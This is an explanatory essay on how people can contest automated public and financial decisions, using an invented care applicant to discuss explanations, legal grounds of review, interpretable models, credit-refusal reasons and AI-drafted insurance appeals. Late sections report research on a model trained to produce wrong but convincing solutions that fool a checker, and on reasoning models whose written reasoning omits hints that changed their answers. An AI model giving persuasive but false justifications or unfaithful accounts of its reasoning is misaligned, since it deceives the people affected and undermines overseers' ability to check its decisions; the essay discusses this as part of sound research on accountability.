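The Dun and Bradstreet judgment assumes that every automated decision has an explanation that is short enough to understand and accurate enough to use. A ten-factor credit score probably has one. But suppose the care authority's system had estimated Tully's need from 300 details in her medical records, none of which moved the score by more than half a point. She is 9 points short of the allowance. An explanation that named the five most important details would account for at most 2.5 of those points, so she could refute all five and still have at most 43.5 points. A list of all 300 would be complete, but she could not use it, and it would be close to the step-by-step description that the Court rejected.

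LIME has a similar problem. A reviewer can infer a nearby error from a LIME result only if LIME's simple linear formula fits the model closely. The formula is likely to fit worse when a model relies on combinations of details, as a more capable one may well do. An operator could avoid the problem by using a system simple enough to show in full, though it might be less accurate.

A capability gap also weakens the rules of thumb that people use to judge an explanation. Suppose a reviewer's rule of thumb is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the model's pattern is wrong in 20 per cent, independently of each other. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the model's pattern about 69 per cent of the time, so the reviewer should take a conflict seriously. If the model's pattern is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, it is at fault in about 16 per cent of conflicts. A reviewer who acts on a conflict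 will then usually be mistaken, even though the explanation is as accurate and readable as before. Sensible patterns can also look absurd. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues note that a very high income may go with irregular self-employment and so with a lower chance of repayment.

Comparing equally good models avoids this problem, because the reviewer only has to count how many of them disagree. The comparison is cheap for a small credit model, but no care authority could afford to train 100 versions of a large language model. The authority could run the same model several times on reworded versions of Tully's file, but that would measure only the model's consistency, and a consistent model might underestimate her need every time.

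## Can a decision be contested without judging its reasoning?

A reviewer who cannot tell whether 41 is the right score for Tully can still check whether the form is accurate, whether the authority could lawfully use her medical records, whether it applied the right threshold, whether the law allows software to make the decision, and whether the authority followed its own procedure. These checks take no skill at estimating need, so the capability gap doesn't affect them. Reviewers should also make few mistakes on them, so overrides on these grounds should add few new errors. Courts have long reviewed experts' decisions in much this way.

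### How courts review experts

A judge who reviews an agency decision made by engineers or doctors usually knows much less about the subject than they do. In judicial review, the judge therefore asks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The judge checks whether the agency had the power to decide, whether it considered what the law required and nothing that the law excluded, and whether its record supports its reasons. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) recommends Australian administrative law, which has developed over about 40 years, as a model for contesting algorithmic decisions.

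A well-known American case concerns car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required manufacturers to fit new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically, but it withdrew the requirement in 1981. Manufacturers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and people could easily detach most of these belts, so the agency was no longer sure that the rule would save many lives. The insurer State Farm challenged the withdrawal, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1983.

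The justices read the agency's reasons, without trying to work out how many lives airbags would save, and found that it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. All nine agreed that this was arbitrary, and the Court sent the matter back to the agency. The justices needed to understand the options well enough to see that one was missing, but they didn't need to be engineers.

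The method depends on a rule that courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time and disregard justifications its lawyers think of later. An AI system could easily write a persuasive defence of the 41 points after Tully appeals. A reviewer should disregard that defence too, unless there is evidence that the system relied on those reasons when it scored her.

Winning such a case usually leads to a new decision, which may be the same as the old one. In 1984 the US government issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection. Tully might win on a point of procedure and then be refused again in a letter with no flaws.

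### Sorting the grounds

Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, suggests treating an automated decision as if a legal system had produced it by applying rules to facts. A person contesting the decision can then question the facts, the rules for drawing inferences from them, and the rules that attach consequences to the result. In Tully's case, these are the form, the step from the form to 41, and the refusal of anyone below 50. Bayamlıoğlu would also let the person question the context, such as who else receives the result, and the people responsible for each part.

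Henin and Le Métayer built a similar idea into a program called Algocate, which uses norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues approve of the concept but consider the program hard to use, because somebody must write out all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. Writing a norm in logical form is easy when it sets a threshold of 50 but nearly impossible when it relies on a word like "need".

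*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) uses two distinctions to classify laws that give people a right to contest. The first is how much the law settles in advance. A "contestation rule" sets out details such as notice and deadlines, while a "contestation standard" merely states that the right exists (*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, 2025). The second is whether the law only provides a procedure or also establishes the grounds on which a person can win.

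The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of the laws that Kaminski and Urban examine, lists billing errors, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, and sets deadlines for the customer and the card company. A cardholder can win a dispute without knowing anything about the company's software. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't list grounds for contesting a decision, so Tully's reviewer would have to work out which ones count. Five of them don't require judging the estimate.

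### Wrong data and forbidden data

Wrong or outdated data is the simplest ground for contesting a decision, because the evidence comes from outside the system. Bellovin's *Contestability* describes *Barry v. Lyon*, a 2016 US appeal won by Walter Barry and others. Michigan had refused them welfare because a database, which did not use AI, wrongly listed outstanding felony warrants for them. Freiesleben and colleagues also mention duplicate entries in a credit history and public records about someone else with the same name. Huang and Grote add a bank that uses the wrong formula for an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, an error a reviewer could find with a calculator.

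Tully's evidence is a statement from her daughter, and the reviewer can rerun the system on the corrected form. Of the five grounds, this is the only one that could directly change the score in her favour if she succeeds.

A system may also use accurate data that the law forbids it to use. To check this, the reviewer needs a list of the inputs and the legal basis for each. If Tully's authority used her medical records without her explicit consent or a suitable law allowing it, the reviewer could order a new score without them. Before asking for this, she should consider that the records may contain the only evidence of her arthritis, and that without them she might score 35.

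Forbidden data is harder to detect when a permitted input stands in for it. Huang and Grote mention ZIP codes, which can reveal race in highly segregated areas. An operator that uses them can truthfully say that its system is never given anyone's race. A reviewer can check the list of inputs without help, but checking for proxies requires comparing results across many people. That takes statistics and access to other files, so the reviewer would probably need outside help.

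### Rules, powers and procedure

The authority may have the facts right but apply the wrong rule. Suppose its regulations set a lower threshold of 40 for applicants over 80 who live alone, and the software used 50 for everybody. Tully, with 41 points, would win without disputing the estimate. Her evidence would be the text of the regulation, her date of birth and her address.

A system can also estimate something other than what the law says the decision should depend on. Huang and Grote note that developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train a system to predict something observable instead, such as health costs in place of health needs. If the authority's system learned to predict how many hours of paid care people use, it would give low scores to people like Tully, whose relatives care for them for free. A reviewer could find this mistake by reading the system's documentation,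 without testing any of its estimates. It may be the most valuable thing to look for, because it could make a score too low even when the form is correct.

An authority also needs legal power to make the decision and to hand it to software or a contractor. The evidence for this is the statute, any formal delegation and a record of who or what made the decision. These documents don't contain information about Tully's health, and she is unlikely to have them. An article on Verfassungsblog argues that rights under the GDPR serve the individual's own needs and that the public often learns how authorities use AI only through litigation and judicial review.

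If the authority had no power to automate the decision, the refusal is invalid even if 41 is right, and an official has to decide again. This ground can also hurt the person affected. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his tax debt, including interest. He still owed the interest because a majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive it, since no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

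The fifth ground is a missed procedural step. Arkansas introduced a method called RUGs for allocating home-care assistance. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), according to Bellovin, the state's supreme court found that the department had failed to give proper notice when it adopted the method. The court didn't have to decide whether RUGs measured need well. But proper notice would not have made the method more accurate, and a department that loses on this ground can usually adopt the same method again by following the proper procedure.

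Procedure can also bring out the missing facts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not end people's welfare payments without a hearing "tailored to the capacities and circumstances" of those affected. Many recipients could not make their case in writing, so the Court required that they be allowed to make it orally. Tully is applying for an allowance, not losing one, so the ruling might not protect her even in the United States. But if her authority's manual tells assessors to ask who helps the applicant, and the assessor left that field blank, she can complain that the procedure wasn't followed. The remedy would be to ask her the question, and her answer would reveal her daughter's role.

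The operator has most of the evidence for every ground except wrong data. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that its decision is fair and complies with the relevant norms. This seems right for these grounds in particular, since an authority that knows which law it relied on can easily cite it, while Tully might need a lawyer to find out.

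### What people want to contest

Whether people would use these grounds is a separate question. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. They based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam designed to estimate the probability that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. The city had not deployed it by January 2024. Each participant read an invented letter that accused them of illegal renting, warned of penalties of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw a sheet describing the system and the features behind the result. The features that contributed most to the risk were the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

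All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of features did not tell them. One said, "Don't give me these numbers", and asked what specifically they had done wrong. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar theoretical argument, that people will accept an automated decision only if it is justified in their eyes.

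Participants who knew little about AI mostly wanted to contest whether the decision was correct, whether the city could legally use AI, whether the policy behind the decision was appropriate, and whether there was proper proof. Those who knew more also raised bias, discrimination and privacy. Challenges to the weights in the explanation or to how developers had built the model came mainly from people with experience in AI fairness. Most of these objections fall under or close to the five grounds, so a reviewer who handled only those grounds would cover much of what the participants cared about.

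The participants were all graduates, most lived in the Netherlands or Spain, and they were imagining a dispute. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. People in Tully's position would probably need more help. Many participants thought it unfair to have to prove their innocence because of a machine's mistake, and several wanted support from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge.

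The interviews also revealed a weakness in relying on checkable grounds. Participants distinguished between renting out a home with a licence and never having rented it out. Someone with a licence can send a copy, but someone who never rented out the home has no such document and would find it hard to prove that no tourists stayed there. Some participants started to question the system itself only in this second situation, and they thought they would have a better chance of challenging it as a group. Their complaint would be that the system had drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate data.

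### Where the five grounds run out

Even errors in the data become hard to contest when there is a lot of data to check. Suppose the authority's system reads 3,000 entries from Tully's medical and pharmacy records. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take almost 17 hours, and she may not know whether a prescription from 2009 is correct. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, she has 30 errors to find.

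Bayamlıoğlu acknowledged the difficulty in a later article, *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022). Where complexity or trade secrecy makes a system impossible to explain to the person affected, the article turns to a second layer of measures, including scrutiny by institutions and designs that are easier to interpret. Those measures may improve the system, but they leave Tully with little to argue about her own file.

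A system may also rely on inferences that appear in no file. In Bayamlıoğlu's examples, an insurer might infer from someone's searches for deep-fryers that they eat fried food, or use spelling mistakes to predict that they are overweight. The authority's system might infer from Tully's few visits to the doctor that she is in good health. The number of visits is accurate, so she has no entry to correct. Bayamlıoğlu notes that in more complex models, the features the software constructs may no longer correspond to anything a person could name.

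Finally, the estimate may be wrong even though the form is correct, the law permits every input, the threshold is right, and the authority had the power to decide and followed the procedure. Tully then has none of the five grounds for contesting the refusal, and the reviewer has to uphold it unless the documentation shows that the system was predicting the wrong thing.

How much this matters depends on why systems make mistakes. Suppose 10 of the authority's 30 wrong refusals come from wrong forms and 20 from poor estimates. If a better system makes only half as many poor estimates, 20 wrong refusals remain, and wrong forms now account for half of them. So as systems improve, checkable errors could become a larger share of the total. But a very capable system might also catch some wrong forms itself, for example by noticing that a woman with severe arthritis is recorded as dressing without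 help. The authority could estimate the real proportions by classifying the refusals it reverses, but this would exaggerate the share of wrong forms, because they are the easiest errors to prove.

### Treating inferences as data

One reply is that a person should be able to contest an inference as well as the data behind it. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) proposed a new data protection right that would allow this. It would cover "high risk inferences", which damage a person's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using one, the operator would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

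Existing law provides only a limited way to contest a decision without judging its reasoning. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland asked to see his marked exam script. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. But it gave only narrow examples of inaccuracy, such as mixed-up scripts or comments that failed to record what the examiner really thought. By the same logic, Tully could demand a correction if the system had produced 61 and a clerk had typed 41, but not if the system had produced 41 when it should have produced 61.

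The proposal would help her most with inferences about her present circumstances. If the authority had to tell her that it had inferred good health from her few visits to the doctor, she could reply that the surgery is up two flights of stairs and she goes only when her daughter can take her. A reviewer could check this by phone. She would win because of a new fact, but she would not have known which fact to offer without being told the inference.

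A right to challenge only unreasonable inferences would not help someone when the operator's inference is reasonable in general but wrong about her, as the link between vegan diets and low iron was for Yaojun in Huang and Grote's example. She would need a right to rebut a reasonable inference with evidence about herself, which is a better rule for individual appeals. Even with that right, nobody can yet rebut a prediction that she will manage alone for the next six months.

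The operator also has to be able to list the inferences, which can be difficult. A large model that reads Tully's whole file might reach a score of 41 without drawing any separate conclusion about her health. The authority could ask the model to write down its inferences, but the list might not match what produced the score.

The score is also an inference, and is high-risk by Wachter and Mittelstadt's definition. Tully could demand that the authority justify it, and the authority would reply that the system is right about 97 per cent of applicants. If every entry in her file was correct and she had nothing to add, the reviewer would have no better basis for rejecting the score than before.

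## Should high-stakes decisions rest only on grounds a reviewer can check?

A legislature could forbid the authority to refuse Tully because of a score that neither she nor the reviewer can check. The strict form of this proposal allows only systems whose workings people can understand. A looser form lets the operator use any system, but each decision must be justified by stated reasons that a reviewer can check.

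### Models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the strict position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that operators should stop using black boxes for such decisions. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. With a readable model, such as a short list of rules or a table of points, a reviewer can see the reasons for a decision because they are what the model computes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) would allow a black box where one is "absolutely necessary", but adds that it is unclear whether this ever happens.

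With a table of points, Tully's letter could show that she got 20 points for living alone, 12 for arthritis, 9 for trouble with stairs and none for washing and dressing. She would see at once where to object. The reviewer would also see that the table gives no points for depending on a relative who is about to leave.

Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but many may not know it is missing, and those who do can't tell how much it should change the score.

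Readable models also tend to use fewer facts, which leaves fewer to get wrong. COMPAS needs more than 130. If the people entering them make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error. With five facts, about 5 per cent of defendants will have one.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that accuracy and readability need not conflict. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and using them to correct the data improved the predictions far more. Rudin also reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than three if-then rules based mainly on age and past crimes. The argument is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and debt.

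Studies of such data since 2025 mostly find that readable models are only slightly less accurate. They often measure accuracy by AUC, which for a lender is the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached 0.917 and a readable model 0.900. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports an average gap of under 5 per cent in accuracy and under 0.1 in AUC, though a gap near 0.1 would be much larger than the 0.017 in the first paper. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its readable neural network matched XGBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees, on some datasets and fell slightly short on others.

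Older work on credit found a larger advantage for complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which complex combinations of models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. Readable models can also be slower to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, and those designed to keep models as short as possible took significantly longer. The extra time shouldn't be a problem for an authority that trains a model once a year.

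A lender can also constrain a complex model without making it readable. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested credit models with rules such as never lowering someone's predicted risk because they asked for a bigger loan. A rule like that would have prevented the contradiction in which a German applicant could borrow 1,382 but not 1,344. The rules reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9 per cent, and typically by less than 0.2 per cent on large datasets. But people still couldn't read the resulting model, so it falls well short of what Rudin wants.

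*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) covers the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. Readable rules settled 93.5 per cent of the organs, and the average cost of the decisions was 9.1 per cent higher than with XGBoost. The added cost was essentially zero for kidneys that passed both the system's certification checks, and most of it came from kidneys that passed only one. If care decisions are similar, a points table would do about as well as a black box on the clear cases and worse on the doubtful ones, where people most need a good decision.

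All these models work from tables of facts, but Tully's medical records include letters from doctors, which a points table cannot use directly. The authority could have a language model extract facts from the letters, such as "arthritis in both hands", with the sentence each fact came from. The points table would then score these facts. A reviewer could check each fact against its sentence, but would find it harder to notice facts the language model had missed. None of these studies measured how accurate this method would be.

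### More mistakes, but provable ones

Suppose the authority can choose between an opaque system and a points table. The opaque system makes the same 30 wrong refusals per 1,000 as before, 10 from wrong forms and 20 from poor estimates. The points table makes 40, 10 from wrong forms and 30 from poor estimates. With either system, 60 per cent of the wrongly refused people appeal, and reviewers correct every wrong form in those appeals. They can detect half of the table's poor estimates but none of the opaque system's. The example ignores correct refusals that reviewers overturn by mistake.

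| Per 1,000 refusals | Opaque system | Points table |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forms | 10 | 10 |
| Poor estimates | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong forms corrected | 6 | 6 |
| Poor estimates corrected | 0 | 9 |
| People still wrongly refused | 24 | 25 |

The two systems come out almost level. The points table makes 30 poor estimates, 10 more than the other system, so it does better if appeals correct more than a third of them. For that, reviewers would have to detect about 56 per cent of the poor estimates that reach them. If only 20 per cent of people appealed, the table would do worse even with perfect reviewers.

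Readability is easily worth having when it reduces accuracy only slightly. If the table made about 9 per cent more poor estimates than the opaque system, a loss like that in the kidney study, it would make about 22 instead of 20. Reviewers would then need to detect only about 15 per cent of the poor estimates that reach them to make up the difference. The strict rule therefore looks worthwhile for a decision based on a short form.

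Only people who appeal get this benefit. In the table above, 16 people who never appeal stay wrongly refused under the points table, compared with 12 under the opaque system. An authority that switches to a readable model should therefore also make appealing easier.

### Any system, if the reasons hold up

Under the looser form, the authority's system could search Tully's records by any method, but the letter would have to give reasons that, if true, justify the refusal under the authority's own rules. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) outlines a procedure for this. It treats the system and the organisation using it as a single black box and requires the organisation to justify the decision.

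In the paper's example, a lender explains that it took the applicant's age into account. This may be true, but it doesn't justify a refusal. The lender would have to cite its policy, for instance that applicants must be of legal age and the loan must end before they retire. The two sides then take turns arguing. The lender argues that the applicant is over 18 and so cannot have a youth loan, and the applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 can. Either side can dispute a premise and force the other to support it, for example with an identity card. Whoever runs out of strong enough arguments loses. The paper proposes this procedure but does not try it on real disputes, and somebody still has to decide which argument is stronger.

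The looser form also reduces accuracy somewhat. Suppose the system correctly concludes from 300 small details that an applicant can manage alone, but no short list of them would justify a refusal. The authority would have to grant the allowance or ask an official to decide. A legislature that adopts this rule accepts that some allowances will be granted wrongly so that people can contest refusals.

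The US workshop on contestability came close to the strict form. Its organisers wrote in a Lawfare summary of the workshop report that techniques incompatible with contestability "simply should not be used" in systems that decide about individuals. A footnote in the report adds that this depends on the context. The report also tells designers to choose a technique that affected people or their representatives can understand, and to keep the option of abandoning automation if people can't contest the results well enough.

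Another of its recommendations would help Tully more directly. An automated system must not replace the criteria in the law, so a person must be able to present relevant factors that the system left out. If the law said "need for personal care", Tully could show that need by means other than the points table. The argument would then be about whether she needs an aide, which the reviewer can at least discuss with her, rather than whether 41 is the right score. The organisers addressed their recommendations mainly to the US government and built on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

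### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have worked under something like the looser form for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, without leaving out any principal one. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if nobody can see how it relates to repayment.

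The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. This works well for a table of points but badly for a system that spreads its decision over 300 details, since the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

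The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit are a good starting point for finding wrong data, and the CFPB has described correcting lenders' mistakes as one purpose of giving them. Someone refused for "length of residence" can check whether the lender has the right moving date. But the notice gives them no way to argue that the factor deserved less weight, and the lender doesn't have to reverse a refusal even if the reasons for it are weak.

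The CFPB had also issued guidance on AI warning lenders that they could not excuse themselves by arguing that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In May 2025 it withdrew 67 documents, including that guidance and a 2023 circular on the same duty. The Federal Register notice (2025) described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the bureau also planned to reduce its enforcement.

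The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the act, the regulation and the official interpretation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none concerns this duty. One of them removes the "effects test", which let people challenge a lending practice that harmed one group more than others without having to prove intent. Applicants still learn which factors counted, but under the regulation they can no longer argue that a factor is unlawful because of its effect on a group. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the changes on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

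Colorado will go further on data from 1 January 2027 by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and to let them correct mistakes in it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### When checking is easier than deciding

Requiring checkable reasons makes the most sense when an answer is harder to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97. Similarly, an AI system might search 2,000 pages of regulations and find the clause that lowers Tully's threshold to 40. The reviewer could read that clause in a minute.

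Refusals are usually harder to check than grants. The authority can grant an allowance because of one clause or one fact, but a refusal implies that nothing in the file or the rules entitles the applicant to it, so the reviewer has to go through everything to confirm it. An operator could let its system grant applications for reasons that staff can check quickly and have staff decide the rest, though they would then be left with the hardest cases.

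Mathematics is the clearest case of grounds that a reviewer can check. A small program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, because each step must follow fixed rules. Many of the mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with formal proofs of this kind. Readers can be sure that such a proof is correct without knowing how the AI model found it or being as good at mathematics as the model, as long as they confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about.

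Nobody can write such a statement for Tully's case, because people disagree about what counts as needing care. The premises would also be facts about her life, which a program cannot verify by logic. A valid proof stays valid whatever anyone learns later, but one new fact about Tully's daughter can overturn a refusal whose stated reasons were all true. A program could check her age, the threshold and the points total, but a reviewer can already check those.

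Researchers have also trained models to write solutions that people can check more easily. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to solve grade-school maths problems and a smaller one to judge whether the solutions were correct. In its helpful role, the strong model earned a reward for correct solutions that the smaller model accepted, and in its sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the smaller model accepted.

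As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training the strong model only to get right answers had made its solutions harder to check, so it matters what developers reward.

The method requires knowing which solutions are right. Maths problems have known answers, but a care authority has no such answers about people's care needs. If it rewarded its system for refusal letters that survive an appeal, it would reward merely persuasive letters as well as sound ones, and the experiment suggests that a model can learn to write convincing wrong answers.

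### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The main objection to the looser form is that the reason a system gives for refusing Tully may not be the real one. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model can never match it perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

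The reasoning a language model writes out before it answers may omit what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. In a care file, an old note that an applicant "tends to exaggerate" could influence a decision in the same way, and the letter explaining the decision might discuss only her mobility.

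A defender of the looser form could reply that a refusal is justified if the stated reasons are true and sufficient under the authority's rules, whatever produced it. That is a good reply when the rules settle the result, but care rules usually leave room for judgment. Suppose the authority has 20 possible reasons for refusal, and each fits one applicant in ten, independently of the others. About 88 per cent of applicants would fit at least one, so the system could refuse any of them for a true reason. If it disproportionately refused people from one neighbourhood, no single letter would show the pattern.

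Treating each stated reason as a rule would expose some of this. If the stated reason for refusing Tully is that she washes and dresses alone, an auditor can look up everyone else with the same tick on their form. If 500 people have it and 200 of them received the allowance, the tick did not decide the outcome by itself, and the authority should explain what did. A reviewer who has only Tully's file can't make this comparison, but the authority could run it automatically for every appeal.

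A reviewer can also change the stated fact and run the system again. If Tully is still refused, either the tick did not matter or another reason was enough on its own, and the letter should have given that reason. The US workshop's organisers recommend that systems be able to reproduce a decision when it is challenged, which requires the authority to keep the exact model version and inputs. Rerunning the system with a changed fact would also help show whether a lender's reasons meet Regulation B's accuracy standard.

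Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might reveal the actual reasons behind its decisions. *Pando* (2026) tested such tools on models that decided by a hidden decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the case, and gave either no explanation or a false one. When predictions of a model's decisions were based on only three examples, the best tool improved their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. For trees with one level, most attempts already exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For trees with four levels, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent, with or without the tools.

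The tools were better at identifying which facts the model used. On the four-level trees, they added 22.7 points to a score that penalises both missed facts and wrongly named ones. An auditor might therefore learn that a system relies on a forbidden fact, such as an applicant's neighbourhood, but not exactly how that fact affects each decision. Real systems may not follow rules as tidy as a four-level tree, so the tools may do worse on them. An auditor would also need access to the model itself, which operators seldom give to outsiders and Tully will never have.

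## What changes when AI drafts the appeal?

Tully has no access to the authority's model, but any chatbot will draft a letter of appeal for her. Since 2024, several services have specialised in writing these letters for Americans whose health insurers refuse to pay. Insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov refused 19 per cent of in-network claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

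The appeal rate depends on whether one counts refused claims or people who report a refusal. The founder of one appeal service put it at 1 per cent of refused claims, according to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). In a survey described in Unell's *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (2026), about half of the people who reported a refusal had appealed. Many refused claims are probably too small for anyone to mention in a survey.

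### From refusal to letter

Joani Reisen had taken Concerta for ADHD for more than ten years when her insurer stopped paying for it, calling it "experimental". The insurer rejected two appeals, although her doctors supported her. She then used Counterforce Health, a free service developed with support from the US National Institutes of Health and the University of Pennsylvania, to generate an 11-page letter. She sent it to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator and won, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025).

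These services all start from the refusal letter. Patients using Fight Health Insurance, built by the software engineer Holden Karau, scan the letter, convert the image to text and delete names and addresses. Healthcare Economist's *AI Health Insurance Technology* (2024) adds that patients can write their own account and upload their plan documents.

The software then looks for the insurer's stated reason for the denial, because that determines what evidence the appeal needs. If the insurer calls a drug experimental, the letter needs approvals and trials. If it wants the patient to try a cheaper drug first, the letter needs proof that she already has.

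AI tools then gather support for the appeal. Counterforce's software checks the plan booklet clause by clause for violations and cites federal regulations, according to *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*, a page from CareYaya, the founder's other company. Claimable, which charges $50, combines the patient's story with medical studies, treatment guidelines, plan terms and local law. In Unell's example, an insurer demands an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI, and the software reuses wording from a past decision in which a California regulator overturned that demand.

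The patient is supposed to check the draft. CareYaya tells users to "skim" it. Patients can correct their own medical history that way, but few could tell whether a regulation cited in the letter exists or is described correctly.

Counterforce users send their appeal letters themselves. Fight Health Insurance will fax a user's letter for $5. Claimable sends the letter to the insurer's appeals department and sometimes to executives, politicians and journalists, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Awesome Capital (2026).

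### How good the letters are, and whether they win

Letters that request approval before treatment resemble appeals. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested how well three commercial models wrote them, using 45 scenarios that doctors had validated. The letters averaged more than 97 per cent of the available marks and contained no invented clinical facts, but they lacked six kinds of administrative content that the models had no access to.

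*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* examined 29 letters by ChatGPT-5. One contained a false statement, citing a trial of an anaemia drug in support of a phosphate drug. Six had the wrong diagnostic code, which might well be enough to get a request denied. Counterforce's founder has claimed a hallucination rate of 0 per cent, according to CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. The nephrology study graded the letters without submitting them to insurers, so it doesn't show how an insurer would have responded.

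The services publish high success rates, but the figures vary. Claimable reported 80 per cent in its pilot. Corridor Business Journal's *AI-powered platform helps patients fight denied insurance claims* gave 87 per cent, and the company's founder claimed 75 per cent in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. Bloomberg reported success for about three in four of some 4,000 patients. Counterforce claimed just over 50 per cent in May 2025, and CareYaya's page gives 70 per cent.

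Fight Health Insurance had passed 1,000 users, but the success rate of its appeals was still unclear, according to Best of AI's *Tech engineer's side project helps people appeal healthcare denials* (2024). The 90 per cent success rate sometimes quoted for the site is Karau's record in 40 appeals of her own, according to beSpacific's *Free site uses AI to help you fight health insurance claim denials*.

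None of these rates isolates the effect of the letter. Claimable checks eligibility first, and at one stage took only autoimmune and migraine cases less than 180 days old. A letter copied to a journalist may work by embarrassing the insurer. The companies also use different baselines. Claimable's comparison implies that half of appeals normally succeed, while Counterforce uses 40 per cent, and real rates vary widely with the type of plan. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing insurance appeals with and without AI drafting. A service with thousands of users could run one fairly cheaply by giving a random half of them an ordinary template.

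The large-sample evidence comes from courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil filings in US federal courts from 2008 to 2025. After generative AI became widely available, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, and the increase remained after adjusting for earlier trends. Self-represented plaintiffs did not win more often than before. In the civil rights and other statutory cases where the increase was largest, courts dismissed complaints that showed signs of AI writing earlier and more often than other complaints.

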